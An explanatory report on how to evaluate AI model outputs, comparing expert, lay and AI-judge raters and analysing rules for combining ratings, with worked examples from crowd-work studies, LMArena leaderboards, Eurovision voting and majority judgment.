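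The people without this experience followed plausible but false rules. They took unusual words as a sign of AI, while frequent users knew the particular words that models overused. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true.

Experience can also go out of date. One of the five frequent users detected at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none after o1-pro's text had been altered to seem more human. This person relied too much on signs of informality, but was outvoted by the other four. Nine participants are too few to show how common such skill is, but the study shows why evaluators should test raters on the task itself and retest them when the models change.

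### Experts who disagree with each other

Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, collected ratings of 1,050 AI answers to questions about the annual reports of seven large technology companies. Five raters scored the answers for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated for each model and quality, ranged from −0.07 to 0.13, with a median of about 0.05. At a single-rater reliability of 0.05, a panel would need 76 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8.

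The paper calls the raters experts, but they had backgrounds in engineering and language technology and were not financial analysts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how often financial experts disagree. The five models' overall averages all lay between 3.92 and 4.08 out of 5, so the answers may also have been too similar to tell apart, as with the grant proposals.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses graders who are more clearly experts. It tests AI models on realistic work tasks, and professionals from the relevant occupations compare the results with a human professional's work without knowing which is which. Two graders agreed on about 71% of comparisons, which is a kappa of roughly 0.4 if we ignore ties and assume neither side is favored overall. That is close to the 0.41 for MFA writers judging the quality of prompted fiction, and far below what we would expect if the professionals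 shared a single standard.

Disagreement among experts limits what one expert's ratings can show. A lay rater who agrees with a professional on 65% of comparisons may look unreliable, but a second professional would have agreed with the first on only 71%. A study of lay raters should report how often its experts agree with each other on the same items. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the lay raters missed something or the question has no settled answer.

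### Expert raters and expert prompts on Arena

The 2024 check of Arena's votes, in which two graduate students re-judged battles after looking up facts, fits the noise explanation well. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the two experts averaged 88%. For GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 76% and 86%. We would see these results if visitors shared the experts' preferences but voted for the wrong model in 9% of the battles with Llama-2-13B and 13% of those with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Such mistakes make the gap between models look smaller without changing their order.

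In the match-up with GPT-3.5-Turbo, visitors agreed with one expert more often than the other expert did. The experts were not specialists in the topics of the prompts, so Chiang and colleagues mainly tested the value of taking time and checking facts. Visitors and specialists could differ more, or in other ways, on prompts that need specialist knowledge.

In November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard called Arena Expert, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general leaderboard for 139 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 nearly tied on the general leaderboard, with 1460 and 1465 points, but Opus led by 1545 to 1440 on the expert one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give Opus an expected win rate against Grok of 49% in general battles and 65% in expert ones.

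Visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so selecting expert prompts also selects expert voters to some extent. It differs from recruiting expert raters, though, because people can ask hard questions when they don't know the answers. A student who pastes in a graduate physics problem supplies an expert prompt and may then vote for whichever solution sounds more confident. Selecting by prompt also leaves out votes from experts who ask everyday questions, such as a physicist who wants a dinner recipe.

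The comparison also varies both the voters' expertise and the difficulty of the prompts. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but harder prompts could widen them even if the voters were no more expert. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on the expert leaderboard, while other models lost 9. Extra reasoning helps most on hard problems, so prompt difficulty could explain that pattern, but not why Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning than with it. To separate the two effects, LMArena would need experts to judge ordinary prompts and ordinary visitors to judge the hard ones.

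### Is lay preference an error or the thing to measure?

Some researchers treat a lay verdict that differs from the experts' as a mistake. The case for this is strongest when users would agree that the verdict was wrong. For example, a person who needs a contract translated wants the meaning to be right but can't read the original to check. If they prefer a fluent mistranslation, they have misjudged it by their own standard. An evaluation that counts such preferences as evidence of quality rewards models for errors that users can't see.

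Others think evaluations should measure lay preference whenever lay people are the users. Most people who buy novels don't have writing degrees, and the general readers in Chakrabarty's study resemble them more closely than the MFA writers do. If those readers enjoy a passage, they aren't mistaken about enjoying it just because experts dislike it. Experts also have tastes shaped by their training and profession. A publisher that followed only the writers' verdict on prompted AI would have misjudged how its customers would react, at least when they didn't know who had written the text. Readers who know that a passage is AI-written may react differently, which a blind comparison can't show.

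An evaluator could test the two positions by pointing out the mistranslated clause or the cliché to lay raters and letting them vote again in private. If they change their votes, their original preference was an error by their own standards, but if they still prefer the same answer, they differ from the experts in taste. None of these studies did this with lay raters. The closest evidence comes from professional translators, who turned against the machine translations once they could read whole documents.

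Disagreements about emotional support are harder to resolve, because the user may understand the clinician's concern and still prefer the response that takes their side. Even if that preference is sincere, the response could leave them worse off a month later. Taking the user's side also affects people who don't rate the response, such as the partner or colleague the user blames. More ratings can't settle how much weight these interests deserve, but following users over time would at least show whether the clinicians' concern is justified.

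For many products, an evaluator needs both user and expert ratings, because users are the best judges of whether an answer was clear, enjoyable or comforting, while experts are better placed to judge whether it was accurate or left out something important. The two sets of ratings should stay separate. In Chakrabarty's study, 19 of the 22 votes on each pair of prompted passages came from general readers. Pooling all the quality votes would give AI a win rate of about 53%, which would not show that the trained writers chose the human passage almost three times out of four.

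## Can more lay raters, or a mixed panel, replace experts?

Experts usually cost more than lay raters, so evaluators want to know how many lay raters can replace one expert. There may be no such number if lay raters share a mistake or preference that experts don't.

### How many lay raters match one expert?

The best-known estimate is that four lay raters can match one expert. It comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, they collected ten workers' ratings of six emotions in each of 100 news headlines, on a scale from 0 to 100. Six experts had rated the same headlines. The table shows how well different raters' scores correlated with the average of five experts.

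| Emotion | One worker | Ten workers | One expert | Workers needed to match an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 | More than 10 |

Two correlations explain most of this pattern. Let v be the correlation between one lay rater's scores and the experts' average, and r the correlation between two lay raters' scores. The average of k lay raters then correlates with the experts at

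v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

As the panel grows, this approaches v/√r. Lay raters can match an expert only if that limit is at least as high as the expert's own correlation.

The figures for one and ten workers imply a value of r for each emotion. For surprise, r is only about 0.07, so a single worker's rating was mostly noise, but the noise was nearly independent between workers and averaging removed much of it. For fear, r is about 0.30 and the limit about 0.77, so around fifteen workers would probably have matched an expert. If the workers had agreed more with each other about fear (r = 0.5) but no more with the experts, the limit would have been 0.59, and no number of workers would have matched an expert.

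Few lay raters were needed to match an expert, partly because the tasks were easy to explain and needed no special knowledge. Snow and colleagues asked only for multiple-choice answers or numbers within a fixed range, and gave short instructions and examples. In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. The majority's choice differed from the expert label in one passage, where the vote was nine to one and the expert label was wrong.

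Later results show that the rate of four lay raters per expert doesn't hold for harder tasks. Adding general readers to Chakrabarty's fiction study would only have confirmed that they differed from trained writers. Averaging crowd workers' ratings did not bring them up to expert level in the empathy study by Kumar and colleagues. An evaluator can estimate the rate for a new task by having several experts and about ten lay raters score the same sample.

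The cost advantage of lay raters has also changed. Snow and colleagues paid $2 for 7,000 ratings of headlines. Petrova and colleagues paid people £9 an hour to chat with two AI models and compare them. Each comparison took about 15 minutes, so it cost about £2.25.

### Four ways to use experts and lay raters together

The simplest mixed design pools everyone's ratings into one verdict, which can work when the groups judge the same thing. When Snow and colleagues added the workers' ratings to the standard, an expert's average correlation with it rose from 0.58 to 0.60 across the six emotions, though it fell for fear. But if the groups have different tastes, the pooled verdict depends mainly on how many raters the evaluator recruited from each group.

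Reporting two panels separately costs the same as combining their ratings, and it shows where the panels differ. Someone still has to decide which panel matters more for a given purpose, but readers can see that decision.

In a third design, lay raters judge everything and experts decide the disputed items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide some evidence on whether disputes identify the hard items. The three, all PhD students in political science, classified texts from 14 studies in their field, and 165 crowd workers classified texts from the same studies using written instructions. On a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 to 0.5, the crowd workers averaged 0.27 on texts that the students labeled unanimously and 0.37 on texts that split them. Lay disagreement is therefore a useful but far from perfect sign of difficulty.

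Experts may not be able to settle the disputed items either. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five specialists with doctorates, who labeled 20 texts from one of two studies. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the AI models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models were divided. One expert's label is a weak standard for items like these, and adding a second expert would show whether there is a settled answer.

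In the fourth design, experts write criteria and lay raters apply them. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with a vague task, deciding whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among crowd workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.05 to 0.36. If we treat alpha as single-rater reliability, the panel needed for a reliability of 0.8 falls from 82 people to 8.

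With the new instructions, the workers' agreement with the students rose less, from 60% to 66%, and that change could be due to chance. Only ten workers used the old instructions and twelve used the new ones, on 20 texts. The students also wrote the instructions and were not specialists in the subject. The experiment is good evidence that criteria make lay raters more consistent, but weak evidence that criteria make them judge as experts would.

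### A costed example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two answers is more accurate for each of 200 prompts. A lay comparison costs £2.25, as in Petrova's study. An expert takes just as long but charges £100 an hour, so an expert comparison costs £25.

In this example, as in an earlier one, lay raters are right 90% of the time on the easy 80% of prompts and 40% of the time on the hard 20%, which contain a plausible falsehood. Experts are right 95% of the time on the easy prompts and 75% on the hard ones. These expert accuracies are roughly what agreement rates of 93% and 60% would imply if every item had a right answer and experts erred independently. The calculation assumes that all raters err independently within each group of prompts.

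| Design | Cost | Correct verdicts | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lay raters | £2,250 | 85.7% | Lay opinion |
| One expert | £5,000 | 91.0% | Expert opinion |
| Five lay raters and one expert, pooled | £7,250 | 87.8% | A combined verdict |
| The same six people, reported separately | £7,250 | Expert 91.0%, lay 85.7% | Where the groups differ |
| Five lay raters; an expert decides unless they are unanimous | £4,800 | 92.2% | Which prompts divide lay raters |
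| Five lay raters; an expert decides only 3–2 splits | £3,150 | 90.0% | Which prompts divide them most |
| Five lay raters with expert criteria | £3,750 | 87.8% to 93.0% | Which criteria an answer fails |

The pooled panel costs £2,250 more than the expert alone. It is also less accurate, because the lay raters outvote the expert on many of the hard prompts. Reporting the expert's votes separately from the lay raters' votes prevents this outvoting.

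Sending only the 3–2 splits to an expert looks like the best value. It uses an expert on about 36 of the 200 prompts, costs £1,850 less than the expert-only design, and comes within a percentage point of it. Using a second expert on those prompts would add about £900 to the cost.

Neither escalation design catches unanimous mistakes, because nobody checks unanimous answers. In this example, all five lay raters would agree on the wrong answer for about three prompts. If 80% of lay raters believed the falsehood instead of 60%, they would do so for 13 prompts, and the more cautious escalation design would be right only 88.4% of the time, less often than one expert. An expert could check 20 randomly chosen unanimous prompts for £500, and in this worse case the sample would include two or three of the mistakes on average.

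The result for criteria depends on how much they raise lay accuracy on the hard prompts, which the evaluator would have to test. If they raise it from 40% to 46%, the same six-point gain as in the political science experiment, most lay raters are still wrong on those prompts and the panel reaches 87.8%. If they raise it to 60%, the panel reaches 93.0%, more than any other design in the table. The cost includes 15 hours of expert time to write the criteria, and the cost per prompt falls if the evaluator can reuse them.

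### Eurovision's fixed weights

The Eurovision Song Contest has long combined expert and lay panels. In each country, a jury of music professionals and the voting public award separate sets of points, and each group contributes about half of the final result. Since 2016, the contest has announced the public's points separately and published both sets for each country. The organizer, the European Broadcasting Union, said in *Eurovision Song Contest voting set for massive change* (2016) that this would increase transparency and keep the winner unknown until the end.

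Eurovision juries and the public often disagree. Robertson (2026), in *Five Jurors To Seven*, compared their rankings of the finalists from 2014 to 2019. The correlation between the public's average ranking and that of jurors over 25 was 0.51. These averages cover dozens of countries, so random noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference. In 2025, Israel's entry came 15th with the juries but second overall after the public vote, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Eurovision announces major voting rule changes* (2026). It won the public vote in Belgium and Spain, where the juries gave it no points, which led to speculation about manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurovision Song Contest televoting rules to be adjusted*. The separate jury and public results revealed the disagreement but couldn't show whether it came from musical taste, political sympathy or organized campaigns.

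Giving juries and the public equal weight has not given them equal influence either. In each Eurovision contest from 2023 to 2025, the winner won the jury vote comfortably but finished more than 100 points behind the public's favorite. This can happen when juries in many countries choose the same song while the public splits its support or backs a song the juries dislike. Suppose one song gets 350 jury points and 200 public points, and another gets 200 and 320. The first wins by 30 because its 150-point lead with the juries is larger than the other song's 120-point lead with the public.

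The same thing can happen when an AI developer averages expert and lay scores. Crowd workers in the study by Freitag and colleagues gave all ten Chinese-English translations nearly the same average score. If experts' scores varied more, a 50/50 average would mostly follow the experts' ranking. The evaluator would have to rescale both sets of scores to the same spread before the weights reflected each group's influence on the result.

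The EBU changed both panels for the 2026 contest. In its announcement of the new rules, the EBU (2025) gave its general aim as protecting the contest's fairness and integrity. According to RTÉ's *Eurovision unveils major voting rules changes for 2026*, the main voting changes were:

- The most votes a viewer could cast with each payment method fell from 20 to 10, to encourage people to support more than one act.
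- Juries returned to the semi-finals for the first time since 2022, with about half of the influence on the result.
- Each jury grew from five members to seven, drawn from a wider range of music professions.
- Broadcasters and artists could no longer take part in outside campaigns that might affect the vote.

ESCToday's *EBU to introduce major changes to the Eurovision voting rules* says the limits on promotion were a response to disproportionate outside influence, including government-backed campaigns.

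Two members of each jury now have to be between 18 and 25, which the EBU said would reflect the contest's appeal to younger audiences. To test whether young jurors vote more like the public, Robertson found 91 jurors under 26 in the older results. Their average correlation with the public vote was 0.42, slightly lower than the older jurors' 0.51. There were only seven young jurors in 2014 and 16 in 2019, so noise in their averages may explain the difference, but there is no sign that they represented the public better. Young and older jurors' rankings had a correlation of about 0.90.

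A juror's country predicted their votes better than age did. Robertson suggests that this is partly because the members of a national jury watch the contest together, though a shared national taste would produce the same pattern. In either case, adding two more jurors from the same country helps less than adding two independent ones. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, for instance, enlarging a jury from five to seven would raise its effective size only from 2.3 to 2.5 independent jurors.

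Even so, small changes to a panel can decide a close contest. Robertson simulated adding two young jurors to each country's past juries. Usually only about two songs a year gained or lost more than 20 points, but Italy would have won in 2019 instead of the Netherlands. Australia would have beaten Ukraine by one point in 2016 if the organizers had also corrected the vote of a Danish juror who had ranked the songs in reverse order. Robertson also expects larger juries to agree more often across countries, which would make landslides in the jury vote more likely. The experts would then gain influence even though their official weight stayed at about half.

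The EBU may change the public vote again. ESCplus España's *Eurovisión plantea eliminar definitivamente las llamadas y los SMS del televoto* (2026) reports a proposal to move all public voting online by 2028 and have each viewer rank three songs, which would receive 12, 10 and 8 points. The EBU had not officially confirmed the proposal when Eurovision Ireland's *#EBU* (2026) covered it in December. A viewer can now give all ten votes to one song, but under the proposal could give a favorite only 12 of 30 points, or 40%. This would reduce the influence of devoted fans and organized voters, but it would also record less about how strongly people prefer their first choice.

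### Which lay raters?

Lay panels drawn from different parts of the public can also give different answers. HUMAINE, the project by Petrova and colleagues, tried to address this by sampling 22 groups based on age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the United States and Britain. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

Petrova and colleagues estimated each AI model's general strength and then an adjustment for each group of raters. The method pulls these adjustments towards zero when there is little evidence for them, which reduces the risk of treating chance differences as real. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data.

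This reweighting can change the winner. Suppose 60% of young raters and 45% of older raters prefer model A to model B. A sample with equal numbers of each gives A 52.5% of the votes. If young people make up only 30% of the population, A's reweighted share is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45%, or 49.5%, and B wins. Reweighting also loses some precision, because each older rater now counts for more than each young one. In this example, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 860 from a sample that already matched the population.

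Models' rankings differed by about twice as many places between age groups as between political or ethnic groups. Differences in rank can exaggerate differences in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate and a slight change in votes could move one past several others. The share of comparisons called ties rose from 9.7% among raters under 35 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over, and from 32% to 39% on task performance and reasoning. A panel of older raters would therefore need somewhat more votes to separate the same two models.

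HUMAINE's raters may still differ from the public in ways that matter. Petrova and colleagues did not balance the sample by education or gender, and census weights can't correct for differences between people who take paid online studies and others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. The statistical model adds the effects of these three traits together, so it can't show whether age matters more among, say, Democrats than among Republicans.

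The traits that matter probably depend on the task. Age mattered most in HUMAINE, but it mattered less than country among Eurovision's jurors. In the political science study, agreement with the students was slightly higher among crowd workers who had more education and among those who followed the news more. Those differences were no longer statistically significant after Nakamura and colleagues controlled for the task each worker had done. An evaluator should balance a panel on the traits that could change the verdict, and a pilot can help identify them.

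### AI judges as a third kind of rater

AI models can now apply written instructions more consistently than many crowd workers. Nakamura and colleagues compared both with the three PhD students on 20 texts from each of the 14 studies. Alpha averaged 0.329 between an AI model and a student, and 0.199 between a crowd worker and a student. The AI models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

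Half of the texts were those on which AI models had disagreed most, which lowered the scores and probably made the comparison harder for the AI models. But GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions from the published papers, which could have favored the AI models. The 0.199 is for individual crowd workers. The average of several workers would agree with the students more closely, as it did with Snow's experts, so the result doesn't show that an AI model beats a lay panel.

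*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides data for estimating how many crowd workers it takes to match one AI judge. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions. OpenAI's o3 scored the assistants' responses by deducting points for listed faults. Using similar materials, 468 crowd workers scored 900 of the responses, and each response received an average of 5.2 ratings. Agreement (alpha) between o3 and the workers' average was 0.583, compared with 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others.

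If we treat these figures as correlations, two workers' scores for the same response would correlate at about 0.20, and the average of 5.2 workers would have a reliability of about 0.57. A new panel would need about six workers to predict that average as well as o3 did. This estimate is rough, because alpha also falls when one rater is stricter than another, and it measures only how well o3 predicted lay opinion. When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they usually sided with o3, but they had written the rubric themselves. They recommend that future studies recruit specialists, such as teachers to judge how well an assistant encourages learning.

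Four AI judges in the same study agreed with each other (alphas from 0.718 to 0.797) more closely than o3 agreed with people. Noise in the human ratings could explain most of this gap, so it need not mean that the AI judges share errors. Even a judge that perfectly matched the crowd's underlying opinion would correlate at only √0.57, or about 0.75, with the average rating from 5.2 workers. Correcting for that noise raises o3's agreement with people from 0.583 to about 0.78, as high as its agreement with the other AI judges.

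The earlier studies by Kohli and by Li and colleagues are better evidence of shared errors. At the error correlation that Kohli found, adding a second AI judge raises the effective number of independent judges from 1 to 1.4, and adding seven more raises it by less than 1. Once a panel has one or two AI judges from different developers, the money is probably better spent on human raters.

AI judges can also help choose which items experts see. In the political science study, the AI models disagreed about three times as much on texts the students disagreed on as on texts they agreed on. AI judges can screen thousands of items at little cost but, like lay raters, they can agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's judges were sometimes unanimously wrong, so experts also need to check some of the items on which AI judges agree.

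On some expert tasks, AI judges cannot yet replace experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, still below the human estimate. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A majority vote among judges that are close to guessing would also be close to guessing, so evaluators still have to ask experts which proposal they prefer.

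## Which rule for combining ratings best resists noise and bias?

An evaluator has to combine the raters' scores into one verdict, and the rule used can decide which output wins. Suppose seven raters score two AI answers, A and B, from 0 to 10, and the seventh rater works for the company whose model wrote B.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
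| Answer B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Five raters prefer A by one point and the sixth sees no difference. The next table shows the results of combining these scores under three rules, before and after the first rater also becomes partisan, giving A 2 and B 10. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores, as in figure skating.

| Rule | One partisan: A | One partisan: B | Two partisans: A | Two partisans: B |
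|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.43 | **6.86** | 5.57 | **7.29** |
| Trimmed mean | **7.0** | 6.4 | 5.8 | **7.0** |
| Median | **7** | 6 | **7** | 6 |

Without the seventh rater, A would lead by 0.83 points on the mean, so a single partisan can reverse a clear result. The trimmed mean keeps A ahead with one partisan but not with two, because dropping one score from each end still leaves one partisan score for each answer. Dropping two scores from each end would put A ahead again, by 6.7 to 6.3.

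Sarkar (2024), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Estimators*, explains that changing one score can move the mean arbitrarily far, but moving the median that far requires changing more than half of the scores. The ends of a rating scale limit the damage, though one rater on a panel of seven can still move the mean by up to 1.4 points.

The median is less resistant to bias than the example suggests. Two partisans can't push it outside the range of the honest scores, but they can move it within that range, which matters when two answers are close. If the third rater had turned partisan instead of the first, both medians would have been 7. A vote on which answer is better would have favored A in either case, by four votes to two, with one tie.

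### What robustness costs when raters are honest

If raters' errors are independent and normally distributed, the mean is the most precise of these rules. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives the median's efficiency in large samples as 2/π, or 63.7%. The median of 157 honest scores is therefore about as precise as the mean of 100. With seven raters, the loss is slightly smaller:

| Rule for seven honest raters | As precise as the mean of |
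|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 raters |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 6.5 raters |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 5.7 raters |
| Median | 4.8 raters |

Dropping two of the seven scores has only about the same effect as losing half a rater, because the dropped scores still help determine which scores are in the middle. *New Techniques for High-Contrast Imaging with ADI* (2012), an astronomy paper that uses trimmed means to process telescope images, treats the median as the extreme case of trimming, in which only the middle value remains.

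The median can be more precise than the mean when some raters are careless. *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* explains that the median is more efficient when very large errors are common. If one score in ten has a typical error five times the usual size, the median's error variance in a large panel is only about 55% of the mean's.

Trimming and medians can also discard an extreme score that is the only correct one. In the example, the seventh rater gave A a 2 out of partisanship, but both rules would also have discarded a 2 from a pharmacist who noticed a dangerous dose that the other six missed. *Selecting medical research data platforms for translational biomedical research* describes a milder case, in which five partner institutions scored how much they needed various features. The median gave little weight to features that only one partner cared about, while the minimum and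 maximum made such disagreements visible. An evaluator can use trimming or medians without losing such warnings by asking raters to report factual errors separately and checking every report.

### Why a median gives no reason to exaggerate

Suppose the first rater sincerely thinks B deserves 7. With the partisan's 10 included, B's trimmed mean is 6.4. If the first rater gives B 10 instead of 7, the trimmed mean rises to 7.0, so the rater gets the result they consider right by giving a false score. Under the median, B gets 6, and no score from this rater can raise it.

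*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the general argument for why raters can't gain by misreporting their scores when the result is the median. A rater whose score is above the median can change it only by submitting a score below it, which moves the result further from what the rater wants. The reverse holds for a rater below the median.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 which other rules have this property. His result has three conditions:

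- The possible results lie on a single line, like scores from 0 to 10.
- Each rater has one ideal result and likes other results less as they move away from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.
- Each rater reports only an ideal result.

Suppose also that the rule treats all raters alike and never picks a result when another would suit everyone at least as well and someone better. Then honesty is always a rater's best strategy only if the rule takes the median of the n raters' scores and n − 1 scores fixed in advance.

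With three raters, an evaluator can choose two fixed scores. Setting them at 0 and 10 gives the ordinary median of the raters' scores, and setting both at 0 gives the lowest of the three. If both are 5, the result is 5 unless all three raters score above 5 or all three score below it. A developer could use this last setting for safety scores, so that an answer gets more than 5 only when every rater scores it above 5.

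A rating can be honest in the sense of Moulin's theorem and still be biased. The seventh rater wants B to get 10 and honestly reports 10, and the median only limits how much that report affects B's score. The theorem also doesn't cover raters who care about which answer wins rather than what score each gets. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much voters need to know about each other to manipulate rules of this type without risk when preferences are not single-peaked. Hiding raters' scores from one another until everyone has finished should therefore make manipulation riskier.

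### Turning medians into a ranking

Whole-number scores often produce equal medians, so a ranking needs a way to break ties. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, proposed a complete method called majority judgment:

1. Raters grade every output on one scale whose grades mean the same to all of them, such as "excellent", "good" and "mediocre".
2. Each output's final grade is its median. If the number of raters is even, it is the lower of the two middle grades.
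3. The output with the higher final grade ranks higher. If two outputs tie, the evaluator removes one copy of the tied grade from each and compares the medians of what is left, repeating this until they differ.

With one partisan, A wins by 7 to 6. If the third rater joins the seventh as a partisan, the medians tie in the first three rounds, at 7, 6 and 7. In the fourth round A has 2 and B has 6, so B wins. Two partisans out of seven can therefore change the result under majority judgment, because the tie-break eventually reaches the extreme scores that the median ignored.

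Balinski and Laraki measured how open a rule is to manipulation by adding the number of raters who could raise an output's final grade to the number who could lower it. With seven raters, this total is at worst 14 for the mean and 8 for the median. They proved that the rules with the lowest worst-case total are those that always pick the score at a fixed rank, such as the median or the second highest.

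They also proved that no grading rule removes every incentive to manipulate a ranking. The median gives partial protection, because a rater who disagrees with the final order can't both raise the median of the lower-ranked output and lower the median of the higher-ranked one. In the example, the third rater could raise B's median from 6 to 7 but could not move A's median from 7.

Averages lack even this protection. Balinski and Laraki's *Judge* uses the nine judges' marks for the six leading men in the short program at the 2001 Four Continents skating championships. If the average had decided the order, any one judge could have obtained exactly the order they preferred by changing their own marks, while still ranking the skaters as before. One judge could have moved the third-placed man down to fifth. The contest was unusually easy to manipulate because four of the six averages were within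 0.17 points of each other, but evaluators face similar gaps when they compare leading AI models.

Majority judgment can also rank one answer above another that most raters prefer. Suppose three raters give one answer 10, 6 and 5, and the same raters, in the same order, give another 9, 7 and 4. Two of the three prefer the first answer, but the second wins with a median of 7 against 6. Balinski and Laraki accept such results because they think a panel should decide what grade each answer deserves, not which answer more people prefer. An evaluator who mainly wants to know which model users would choose has less reason to accept them.

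The method was tested in practice at a 2006 wine competition in Bordeaux, where 60 judges in juries of up to five graded 1,247 wines on a five-level scale. A preliminary evaluation found that the method distinguished the wines correctly but recommended adding levels, because 97% of the grades fell into three of the five. When raters use so few levels, many items tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides more of the ranking.

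### Giving accurate raters more weight

The rules so far treat all raters alike. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* points out that giving more accurate judges more weight would improve a majority vote.

Suppose that three raters err independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first calls an answer correct and the other two call it wrong. If correct and wrong answers are equally common, the odds that this one is correct are

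(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1

The best weights therefore let the first rater overrule the other two, which makes the verdict right 90% of the time, compared with 79% under an equal vote.

The difficulty is finding out who is accurate. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that estimates this from the ratings alone:

1. For each item, use the raters' votes as a first estimate of how likely each label is to be correct.
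2. Treat those estimates as the truth and calculate how common each label is and how often each rater gives each label when another is correct.
3. Use these error rates to estimate the correct labels again, as in the calculation above.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Because the algorithm tracks each kind of error separately, it can use ratings from a biased rater. If someone rejects half of all correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, their approval is very strong evidence that an answer is correct, while their rejection is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

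The algorithm's weakness is its first step, which estimates the correct labels from the raters' votes. Suppose five lay raters and two experts check 100 answers. Everyone judges 80 of them correctly, but the other 20 contain a plausible falsehood that misleads all five lay raters and neither expert. On those 20, the initial estimates favour the lay raters' wrong label. Measured against the majority, the lay raters appear 100% accurate and the experts 80%, when in fact the experts are 100% accurate and the lay raters 80%. The algorithm then gives the experts less weight and assigns the false labels a higher probability.

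Questions with known answers can prevent this. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed such a method for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a valve. Each expert gives a range of plausible values for the quantities of interest and for a set of test questions whose answers the organizer knows. The organizer then scores two things:

- Calibration is how well the expert's stated confidence matches the results. If an expert gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true value.
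- Informativeness is how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight. Raters who label AI answers don't usually give ranges, but an evaluator can similarly weight them by their accuracy on answers that specialists have already checked.

The test has to resemble the real task. If it contained only answers that were easy to judge, the five lay raters and two experts would all get full marks. The partisan who scored B might also do well on a test that didn't involve their employer's model, so the test should include unlabeled answers from every model being compared.

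A test used to weight raters also has to be long enough to tell them apart. If one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the weaker one will get the higher score on about 18% of 20-question tests, compared with 4% of 100-question tests. With a short test, it is safer to exclude raters who clearly fail and weight the rest equally than to weight each rater by score.

### When weights beat equal votes

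Recent evidence comes mainly from AI judges, which can rate thousands of items cheaply. *AGORA* (2026) introduces a method that gives more weight to judges whose scores better distinguish good answers from bad ones. The more the judges differed in reliability, the more this method outperformed the mean and the fewer items it needed to do so. Across 100 random groups of judges and three benchmarks, it matched human rankings better than the other standard methods. Dawid and Skene's algorithm needed several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, probably because it must estimate many more error rates.

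Weights helped much less in Kohli's study. On the main set of questions, nine AI judges fell 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would have achieved, because they shared mistakes. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, or about 2.4 points, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

On another set in the study, choosing one judge would have worked better than weighting all nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time, 6.5 points above the majority vote's 77.7%, while the two weighting methods improved on the majority by at most about 1.5 points. Weights based only on individual accuracy count the other eight judges as independent evidence, so a group that repeats one mistake can still outvote the best judge. However, Kohli identified that judge with hindsight, and an evaluator would need test questions to do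 so in advance.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the best voting method also depends on whether errors are shared by most of the judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They therefore recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data. Their ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

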